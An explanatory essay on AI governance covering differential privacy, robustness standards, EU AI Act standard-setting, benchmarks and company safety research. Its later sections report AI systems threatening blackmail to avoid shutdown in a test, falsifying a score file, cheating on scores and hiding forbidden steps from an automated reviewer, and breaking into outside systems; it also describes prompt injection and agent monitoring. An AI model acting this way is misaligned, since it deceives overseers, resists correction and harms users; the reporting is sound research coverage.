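Differential privacy has moved further from research result to technical standard than any other mathematical guarantee in the field. It addresses the old statistical problem of how to publish facts about a population without exposing the people in it. Removing names is not enough. In the 1990s, Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, found the Massachusetts governor's records in supposedly anonymous hospital data by matching his date of birth, sex and postcode with the electoral roll.

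In 2006, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published a definition that does not depend on what an attacker already knows. Dwork and McSherry worked at Microsoft, the other two at academic institutions in Israel. Take any two databases, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A randomised computation M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

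P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

This ε measures loss of privacy and is unrelated to the ε that limits changes to a picture. At ε = 0, the output reveals nothing about the data. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. The definition still allows people to learn general facts. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can draw conclusions about a smoker whether or not she took part.

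Randomised response, the simplest method that satisfies the definition, predates it. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the method in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. In one version, each person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 3/4 and gives the opposite answer with probability 1/4. Someone whose true answer is yes is three times as likely to say yes as someone whose true answer is no, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, about 1.1. If an employer thought there was a 1% chance that a worker used drugs, a "yes" from her would raise that estimate only to 2.9%.

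The survey can still estimate the share of people whose true answer is yes. If that share is p, the expected share who say yes is 1/4 + p/2, so when 40% say yes, the estimate of p is 30%. With 1,000 respondents, the noise doubles the margin of error to about six percentage points either way. With a million, the margin falls to 0.2 points.

Privacy losses add up. If the same worker answers ten such questions, each with fresh randomness, the total ε can reach 10 × ln 3, or about 11. If all ten questions concern the same fact and every answer is yes, the odds would be multiplied by 3¹⁰, raising the employer's suspicion from 1% to 99.8%. This additivity made the definition useful to engineers because it lets them set a privacy "budget" and subtract the ε of each data release from it.

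An organisation that already holds everyone's data can do better by adding noise once, to the final result. One person changes a count by at most 1, and noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough to hide that change. At ε = 0.1 the count will be off by about ten on average, which hardly matters for a city but makes the count useless for a hamlet of thirty people.

### Google, Apple and the 2020 census

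In 2014 Google described RAPPOR, a version of randomised response used in its Chrome browser. The company wanted to know, for instance, which home pages were common among users, because malicious software often changes them. If the browser added fresh noise to each of its repeated reports, the noise would average out, as in the example of ten answers. RAPPOR therefore has the browser generate a noisy answer once, then store and reuse it. It adds a second layer of noise to each report so that the stored answer does not become a way to track the user.

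Apple announced its own system in 2016 for learning which emoji and new words people type, but did not publish its ε at first. In 2017, academics from the University of Southern California, Indiana University and Tsinghua University reverse-engineered the Mac software to find it. Each piece of data had an ε of only 1 or 2, but the system allowed a total of up to 16 a day across the four uses Apple had announced, and this limit reset each morning. At ε = 16, the formal limit on how much an output can reveal is a factor of about nine million. Apple objected to adding up losses from different kinds of data, and later published its settings. The objection has some force if the kinds of data are unrelated, but the definition does not depend on that assumption, and its main attraction is that it avoids assumptions of this kind.

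The US Census Bureau had a different reason to adopt the method. Its staff had reconstructed individual records from the tables of the 2010 census and matched them with commercial data, and they reported that this identified about 52 million people, or 17% of the population. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper of the University of Minnesota replied that much of the reconstruction's success was what chance alone would produce. The bureau went ahead, and in 2021 it published the figures that states use to draw electoral districts with a total ε of 19.61, of which 17.14 was for data about people and the rest for housing. (It used a relaxed definition, which lets the limit fail with a tiny probability.)

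The bureau had tried smaller values of ε first. Researchers at Harvard examined trial data with an ε of 12.2 and found that the noise made it hard to draw districts of equal population. The errors also tended to lower the counts in racially mixed areas. Alabama sued to stop the method, but a panel of federal judges rejected the state's request. The bureau responded to its critics by using more of the privacy budget to improve accuracy.

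Privacy researchers could also complain that the bound guarantees very little, since e^17.14 is about 28 million. The bound describes the worst case, and real attackers may gain far less, but users who count on that are relying on judgement about attackers, which the definition was supposed to make unnecessary. Neither complaint shows a mistake in the mathematics. The theorem gives how much accuracy is lost at each level of privacy, and someone still has to decide how much to give up.

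Companies made contributions to differential privacy that theorists working alone could hardly have made. Randomised response needs enormous numbers of respondents, and a browser maker has them. RAPPOR stored its randomised answers to deal with daily reporting, a problem that a theorist studying a single survey could ignore. In 2012 Ilya Mironov of Microsoft showed that the textbook way of adding noise fails on real computers. Because of how computers round numbers, some outputs are possible from one database and impossible from its neighbour, which reveals what the noise should hide. The error came from a mismatch between the proof's assumptions and the real machine, as did the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues later found in verified systems. But outsiders had to discover what settings Apple used.

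### Guidelines for judging a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy had been in commercial use for almost a decade when governments began to write rules for it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) saw a need for common terms because a software vendor might promise that nobody could ever re-identify a person in a database, and few customers can judge how reliable such a promise is. An executive order in October 2023 required NIST to write guidelines, and NIST published a draft that December. The next president revoked the order in January 2025, but the guidelines remained in place.

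Near, Darais and colleagues published the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* in March 2025. Joseph Near works at a university, David Darais at the software company Galois, and their two co-authors at NIST. The guidelines arrange the questions a buyer should ask in a "pyramid". At the top is the strength of the formal guarantee, including ε and what counts as one person's data. Lower levels include the correctness of the software and basic security, because a small ε does not help if anyone can copy the original database. The guidelines also list "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes in turning the mathematics into a working system.

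The strength of a differential privacy guarantee depends as much on what counts as one person's data as on ε, the limit on privacy loss. Suppose a taxi company guarantees ε = 1 for each journey. A commuter who takes 400 journeys a year could have a total privacy loss of 400. If the company instead guaranteed ε = 1 for each passenger, that limit would cover all of her journeys together. The company could report ε = 1 in either case.

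The guidelines help people judge claims, but don't require anyone to use differential privacy or keep ε below a particular value. An auditor can run a program many times on two neighbouring databases and compare how often each result appears, but this can only show that ε is at least a certain size. To show that it is no larger, the auditor needs a proof and the code. Attacks on image classifiers have the same limitation.

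### Robustness in international standards

Robustness has a definition and several measurement methods, and standards committees have taken it up too. SC 42, the joint AI committee of the international bodies ISO and IEC, covers the robustness of neural networks in its 24029 series. The first part, from 2021, is a technical report that gives an overview. Genorma, a catalogue of standards, lists it among the published documents of Europe's JTC 21.

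The second part, ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), deals with proof. It gives a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods, which include the interval bounds and verifiers used in certified robustness. One property it covers is stability, which a robustness certificate establishes for an image: the network's answer stays the same throughout a stated range of inputs.

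The ISO draft was open for voting from July to October 2022, and the standard appeared in August 2023, about five years after researchers first trained networks on interval bounds. That is quick for a committee, and was possible partly because the standard describes how to carry out an assessment but leaves the hardest choices to the user, including how large the range of inputs must be and what share of inputs has to pass. A manufacturer can therefore follow the standard and still get a poor result. A regulator would have to set the input range and pass rate to turn the standard into a performance requirement.

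### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but does not specify that level. The systems must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The Act suggests backup systems and fail-safe plans for this purpose. Developers of systems that keep learning after release must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. Where appropriate, cybersecurity measures should address attacks such as adversarial examples and tampering with training data.

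The word "appropriate" is too vague for engineers to test against, so European standards are meant to define it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate subjects for these standards to cover. Requirements for a camera's resistance to fog and to an attacker's sticker may therefore end up in different documents, although the same weakness in its neural network could cause both failures.

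Serbia's standards body, ISS (2025), gave the public until 6 January 2026 to comment on prEN 18229-2, the draft standard for accuracy and robustness. Drafts of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), whose first part deals with logging, went out for comment in May 2026.

| Document | Subject | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July, reference in the Official Journal on 14 October |
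| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In development |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | In development |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | In development |

Only the first has legal effect. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the document gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management. It gives none with Article 15. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published documents from JTC 21 and 35 in development, but most of the published ones give no presumption of conformity with the Act. These include a technical report on the environmental sustainability of AI and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists.

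### Why the standards are late

In May 2023, the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the committee missed that deadline and another in August 2025. The first reference appeared in the Official Journal 41 months after the request.

Some of the delay comes from the subject. Earlier European product standards dealt with matters such as whether a toy catches fire, but the AI standards also have to protect fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. JTC 21 also had to write on about ten subjects at once while the Act was still changing. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements and with how the standards fitted together.

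One dispute alone delayed the work by more than a year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Large American companies wanted to base the quality management standard on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. A company following it could in principle have weighed a danger to the public against its own profits. The Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable, and the committee went through it line by line to decide what to keep.

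In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took a shortcut to finish the standards sooner. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that drafts approved by the national bodies at the public enquiry will skip the formal vote, and that comments from the enquiry will wait for the next version. The organisations also gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group of writers. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned of damage to consensus and other serious side effects. Leaving comments for the next version resembles iterative deployment, which also puts a version into use and corrects it later. However, companies could be following a legally binding requirement while everyone on the committee knows its flaws.

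Parliament and the member states then postponed the deadlines, citing the missing standards as one reason. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

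The new dates may leave enough time. EN 18286 went to public enquiry in late 2025 and gained its legal effect about a year later. If the drafts of May 2026 take as long, they will gain theirs in the first half of 2027, leaving companies a few months to apply them before the first deadline. The robustness draft is less encouraging, because it was still unfinished nine months after its comment period closed in Serbia. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It points their developers to a voluntary code of practice, which brings no presumption of conformity.

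### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the people who write these standards, and participants promise not to reveal who else took part. Corporate Europe Observatory tried to identify them and found 143 people. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", then added people whom others described as members and a few from conference programmes.

| Group | People | Share |
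|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The 55% figure for industry combines the first two rows. Almost a quarter of the company representatives worked for American corporations, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. More than half were European, and most European companies had only one representative.

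This count omits at least 57 people, since the Commission put the total at more than 200. Consultants also have an obvious commercial reason to advertise their membership on LinkedIn, while a civil servant may have none, although the researchers see no reason to think that some groups report their membership more than others. The researchers also could not confirm every claim of membership.

The committee's own count gave a different result. In March 2025, a group within JTC 21 sent members a questionnaire about their backgrounds. The Commission says the answers show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders cannot check how many members replied. Two months earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority.

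The word "independents" may explain part of the difference. If the 24 consultants described themselves as independents, industry's share of the 143 would fall from 55% to 38%. Whether a consultant counts as industry depends on who pays them, and consultants do not have to disclose their clients.

### The charge of industry capture

Head counts are a poor guide to influence. An official on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. Whoever writes the first draft has an advantage, because others then argue about that draft. Of the international standards that JTC 21 was drawing on, seven had a named editor, and in six cases the editor came from a company.

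National bodies vote on the finished drafts, and a company can join the body of every country where it has an office. An anonymous participant described people from seven countries who made much the same point and all had the same manager. Microsoft staff have regularly led at least three national delegations. By the campaigners' count, 4% of the French committee's members came from civil society. The British committee had two such members out of 89.

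Consumer groups, trade unions, environmental groups and small businesses each have an official organisation to represent them in European standard-setting. These organisations can take part in discussions but not vote. The EU pays for much of their work. The trade unions' organisation receives about €366,000 a year, which would cover a handful of staff, for all its standards work, not just AI. People from universities typically pay their own travel costs, and working on committee drafts leaves them less time to write papers.

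Much of this evidence comes from anonymous sources chosen by a group with a firm view of lobbying, and it shows access more clearly than results. In the best-documented test of influence, the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, large companies pushed for their preferred text but failed to get it adopted unchanged, which suggests that the Commission's power to refuse a standard can work. But nobody had challenged the document's definition of risk in the international committee, where companies are even more dominant. It was challenged only when European law gave someone a reason to examine it.

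The Commission replies that turning a law into technical requirements takes people who know the technology, and that companies will be the main users of the result. The history of differential privacy supports this, since a committee without engineers could easily have overlooked the rounding error Mironov found or the repeated reports in RAPPOR. A committee of theorists might also require a robustness certificate for every high-risk system, which would make any product based on a large language model illegal because nobody can produce a certificate for such a model. A committee of vendors might require only a written record of whatever tests each vendor prefers. Both standards would be bad, but the second is more likely with the present membership.

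Corporate Europe Observatory wants the Commission to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups, which require members to disclose their affiliations and have no conflicts of interest. The Commission answers that a ban on conflicts would exclude every AI provider. That is a good reason to let companies take part, but it does not justify keeping their names secret. The Commission also argues that publishing working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

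In 2024 the EU's highest court held that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law, but it did not rule on minutes or membership lists. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, raised that gap with the Commission's president in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. In November her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she had asked the Commission for more openness in the process.

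### Benchmarks as unofficial standards

Most AI developers have so far paid more attention to benchmarks than to standards committees. A benchmark becomes an unofficial standard without any vote, as companies report their scores on it, customers compare those scores and researchers choose problems that will raise them. The limit of eight brightness levels in many robustness papers became common because early papers used it and later researchers wanted comparable results. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks, so some of these habits may become part of the law.

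SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere released in 2023, measures whether a model can repair real software. The model receives a description of a fault in an open-source project and has to change the code to fix it. A set of tests then checks whether the repair works. In 2024 OpenAI had software developers screen the problems and released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that passed. For about a year and a half, nearly every leading company quoted a score on this set when it released a model.

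OpenAI gave up on the coding benchmark in February 2026. The Decoder's report *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes the audit behind the decision. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those roughly 82 problems made up 16% of the full set, so a perfect programmer could still have lost up to 16 points. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that had memorised the accepted answer could pass a test that rejected other correct solutions. Both faults matter most near the top of the scale, where companies were competing over a point or two.

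OpenAI recommended a newer set, Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement. It withdrew that recommendation too after another audit later in 2026.

A committee could hardly have acted as fast as OpenAI, which dropped two benchmarks within months. JTC 21 needed more than a year to deal with one unsuitable document. The problems and tests in SWE-bench Verified were also public, so anyone could have run the same audit, which is impossible with a confidential draft. But for most of the benchmark's life, no such audit changed what companies reported. The faulty tests had passed human screening in 2024 and stayed in use until OpenAI, whose own products were being scored on them, checked them again. No rule required OpenAI to publish what it found, and none requires its competitors to stop quoting their scores.

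## Safety research inside AI companies

AI companies can choose not to publish most of what they learn about the safety of their own models, as OpenAI could have done with its audit of SWE-bench. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report critical incidents to the state, but not to release their research. The researchers who make a finding usually can't decide whether it leads to a paper, a change in training, a delayed release or nothing.

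### From a finding to a decision

If a company researcher discovers that an unreleased model sometimes reports finishing work it has not done, executives probably commissioned the project, at least indirectly, by deciding which safety teams to fund. Some ideas also come from outside the company. For example, Anthropic's fellowship pays researchers to spend several months on a safety project with its staff.

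The finding has to reach senior managers to affect the release. The large developers' safety frameworks name the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems is rated "High" and needs safeguards before release. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many of the best-defended systems without human help is rated "Critical" and needs safeguards even during development. An internal advisory group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. OpenAI said in September 2024 that a board committee led by Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University could also delay a release over safety concerns.

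That version of the framework tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. Falsely reporting unfinished work as complete is not one of them, so the researcher would have to persuade whoever runs the ordinary release review. The GPT-4o update showed that this is hard to do without a measurement.

Staff can stop a training run more easily. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the rules OpenAI announced in August 2026. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors raising a concern. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The whole process should take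 about an hour, whereas in July OpenAI needed nine days to connect the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents. These times are targets, though, and the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

### Limits on publication

Managers can also hold back a paper. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share work that competitors could exploit, or that made its Gemini models look worse than others. The company reportedly blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws, and said it gives the affected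 developer time to fix them first.

Delaying publication of an attack can protect users, since anyone can use a published attack until someone fixes the weakness. A six-month embargo meant to keep a method from competitors has no such benefit. If the method makes models safer, other companies' users go without it during that time.

Publication counts provide some support for the newspaper's account. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found that Google DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. They suggest that the company was deliberately publishing less and had also moved from pure research towards running the Gemini product. But the same data show notable declines at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no such policy, and Maganur and Kejriwal's count of academic AI preprints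 rose sharply in 2024. Gaps in the database may therefore explain part of DeepMind's apparent fall.

Companies may start to withhold whole models as well as papers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers from companies, universities and non-profits, held in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on what companies would do with a model that could meaningfully speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep it for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason given for keeping it internal was that a release would help competitors, followed by the need to save computing power for the company's own research. Those who expected a release mostly thought companies would need the revenue. Only 25 of the 182 people invited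 took part, so the proportions are rough.

### What companies publish about safety

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025. They came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. A keyword search and a language model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and the language model then put each into one of eight categories:

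- testing and evaluation
- alignment, which means making a system behave as people intend
- interpretability and transparency
- ethics and bias
- privacy and security
- the safety of agents
- policy and governance
- risks and behaviour after release

Safety papers made up about 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities', with each paper divided among institutions according to where its authors work. The companies concentrated on testing and alignment, while the universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

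Citation totals can depend heavily on one paper. In the dataset, OpenAI's generative AI research has a total of 17,709 citations, but this excludes a 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which alone had about 13,000.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks in everyday use. They found them in 6% of academic papers and 4% of company papers, and concluded that companies severely neglect these risks. The pattern looks more mixed if we divide the counts for each topic by the number of papers each group wrote.

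| Topic | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Made-up facts and coding errors | 8 | 16 |

Relative to their output, companies wrote about factual and coding errors twice as often as universities did, and about misinformation a third as often. This difference would be expected from the economics of research, because customers notice a wrong answer or a broken program, while the harm from misinformation falls mostly on other people.

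The keyword counts are a crude measure. Only 18% of the papers that mentioned finance were about safety, so a paper about a program that summarises company accounts could count as research on a high-risk use. Papers were sorted into eight categories based on their titles and abstracts, and a paper on both testing and bias could go into only one. Strauss and colleagues also work for a project that campaigns for more disclosure by AI companies.

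The largest gap in the dataset is unpublished work. Only four of the collected papers dealt with moderation and filtering, although the companies run filters on their products every day. A company that tests for a danger and keeps the results private looks the same in the dataset as one that never tested for it.

### What companies build into their agents

A company's products also indicate which safety research it uses. Many agents read web pages and emails, and attackers can hide instructions in this text, a technique called prompt injection. For example, an agent asked to summarise an email might find an instruction to forward the user's passwords.

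*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares 59 academic papers with 21 agent products available in April 2026. It sorts the defences that involve a user's intentions into five kinds.

| Defence | How it works | Papers | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | The user restricts the agent to certain folders, programs or websites | 4 | 16 |
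| Run-time approval | The agent asks the user before it acts | 5 | 15 |
| Policies | The user writes rules for the agent | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labels | Labels on data limit what the agent may do with it | 8 | 0 |
| Intent anchoring | A second model checks each action against the user's request | 5 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues think companies learned from deployment. Developers working separately arrived at the same three defences, all of which let people state directly what they want. Trust labels, by contrast, require users to think about where each piece of data came from and what it may influence, which few people are used to doing. A second model has to infer what the user meant, and an attacker who can fool the agent may also fool the second model.

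But their own evidence shows that the popular defences work badly. One request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of approval prompts, and research on web browsers found that people clicked through more than 90% of some security warnings. Many products let users write rules in ordinary language and rely on the agent to obey them, although a successful prompt injection could make the agent ignore those rules. Counting the products that include a defence shows that companies can sell it, but doesn't measure how many attacks it stops.

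Companies may also be ignoring stronger methods. Software can attach trust labels to data, so the labels need not burden the user. CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that break a stated rule. In its designers' tests, it completed 77% of a standard set of tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without this protection. A company might reject that tradeoff because customers would notice failed tasks more than prevented attacks. It might also prefer approval prompts because they let it say that the user agreed to the action that went wrong.

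The gap between the two groups is smaller than Wang and colleagues suggest. They describe the undeployed methods as the most heavily studied, but policies have the most papers and appear in two-thirds of the products. Some of the research is also recent, so companies may not have had time to adopt it.

A trial could help decide between these explanations. It would give ordinary users agents with different defences, attack the agents, and count both the successful attacks and the tasks completed. Few researchers run such studies. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 specialists in AI safety and ethics, most of them academics, who named lack of time and money as the main obstacles to research with human participants. One put the cost of a planned study at $300,000, while another said a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Companies have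 the money and the users, but interviewees said many companies lack formal ethics review. Some also doubted that companies would report results neutrally.

### Research that depends on inside access

The best argument for doing safety research in a company is that its staff have access to unreleased models that outsiders lack. A company researcher who finds a fault may be able to test a fix the same week, while a professor has to persuade a developer to act. Companies can also support long-term scientific work. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* cites as an example the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, half of which went to two Google DeepMind researchers for predicting the shapes of proteins.

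One example of safety-related research is Anthropic's work on how its Claude models represent ideas they have not put into words. The paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, started from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared "workspace" that many parts of the brain can use. No product required knowing whether language models have something similar.

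The researchers looked for patterns of activity that make a model more likely to say a given word later. They measured how much a small change in each of the network's internal numbers affects the score of each word. If raising one number by 0.01 raises the score for "spider" by 0.03, the rate of change is 3. A table of these rates is called a Jacobian. Averaging it over many texts picks out patterns linked to the word in general, not just in one sentence.

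Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) tests whether the model uses these patterns to reason. The researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" appeared inside the model, although neither the question nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. When they removed the strongest patterns, the model still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped almost to zero.

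The researchers also used the method to show that a reassuring safety test was misleading. In the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never resorted to blackmail, but the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active as it read the emails. After the researchers suppressed these and related patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on recognising the test, which repeating the original test could not have revealed.

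Another example is harder to interpret. In a scenario from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was asked to improve a system's performance and instead falsified the score file. The pattern for "manipulation" was active as it wrote the false numbers. Anthropic thinks this probably reflects an intention to deceive, but programmers also use the term "data manipulation" without meaning anything dishonest.

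Outsiders have checked some of this work. Anthropic released code and invited comments in a process that resembled peer review, except that the company chose the reviewers. It published the comments as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weights model. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific theory, asked for evidence that ideas enter the workspace in an all-or-nothing way, as they do in people. Anthropic's team added an analysis that partly supported this.

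Nanda's replication also slightly weakens the argument from access, because it shows that people outside Anthropic could have made at least part of the discovery on a public model. But only someone with Claude's weights could have learned why Claude passed the blackmail test.

### AI systems as safety researchers

Computing power and early access mattered even more in a study of whether AI agents can do safety research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to reduce, including flattery, deception and obedience to hidden instructions. Chen did the work through Anthropic's fellowship, Wen is at Berkeley, and Kirchner works at Anthropic.

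Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small public model, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. It then tried again, using what all five had learned. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

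A rise from 60% to 80% therefore counts as 0.5. The scoring program took the geometric mean of the scores on three to five benchmarks. Scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 average 0.33 but have a geometric mean of 0, so an agent could not succeed if it neglected one benchmark.

For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Each agent costs about $4 an hour, and a full run costs up to $960, excluding the training chips.

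The comparison with people is much weaker. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours, at $150 an hour, to propose a method. For each of the seven faults they worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. But the researchers could not see results and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison.

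They also looked for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, an agent copied a benchmark's format or tried to hide a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. The true rate may be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8, which also powered the agents, did the final check and may have missed tricks it would use itself.

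In an experiment that would have been impossible outside the company, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. With about 60 hours of work and only about 2,400 training examples, the agent produced a model that scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the agent had spent those hours improving the model's score on that same audit, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with many other problems.

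The small models, code and benchmarks are public, so anyone can repeat the main experiments, but only Anthropic can repeat this experiment. The method also works only on faults that someone already knows how to measure. It might have produced a fix for GPT-4o's flattery within days, but only after OpenAI had decided to test for it.

### The Superalignment team

A capable safety team with good access also needs computing power, which executives may give to something else. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that July. Even if OpenAI kept this promise, the team's share would shrink as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by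 2023 and 1,000 by 2027, the team's 20 units would be 2% of the total.

The team published some results, including a December 2023 study of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. But in May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given it the promised share of computing power and had repeatedly turned down its requests. Sutskever and Leike both left that month. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power for crucial research. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups.

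OpenAI has never published how much computing power the team received, so the evidence comes from people who were unhappy with the outcome. Still, several of them gave Fortune similar accounts, and nobody disputes that the company ended a four-year project after less than a year.

### Pledges to pause

A written rule could protect safety work better than a promise of resources, if executives cannot easily change the rule. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Semafor reported in February 2026 that a new version had dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

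OpenAI had already given itself a similar exception. In its April 2025 framework, the company said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The argument for these exceptions is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will take the lead, and the world may end up with more dangerous AI. That could well be true, but every developer can reason the same way. In a close race, no company has a significant lead, so none has to pause, even though that is when companies are most likely to cut corners. Each company also judges for itself how large its lead is.

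### The pauses of 2026

A few months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, both companies did pause some of their work. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then let individual projects resume once they had better security. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. The company had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research. The pause also delayed safety research, though the company prioritized moving that work to more secure systems.

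OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, after its own models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

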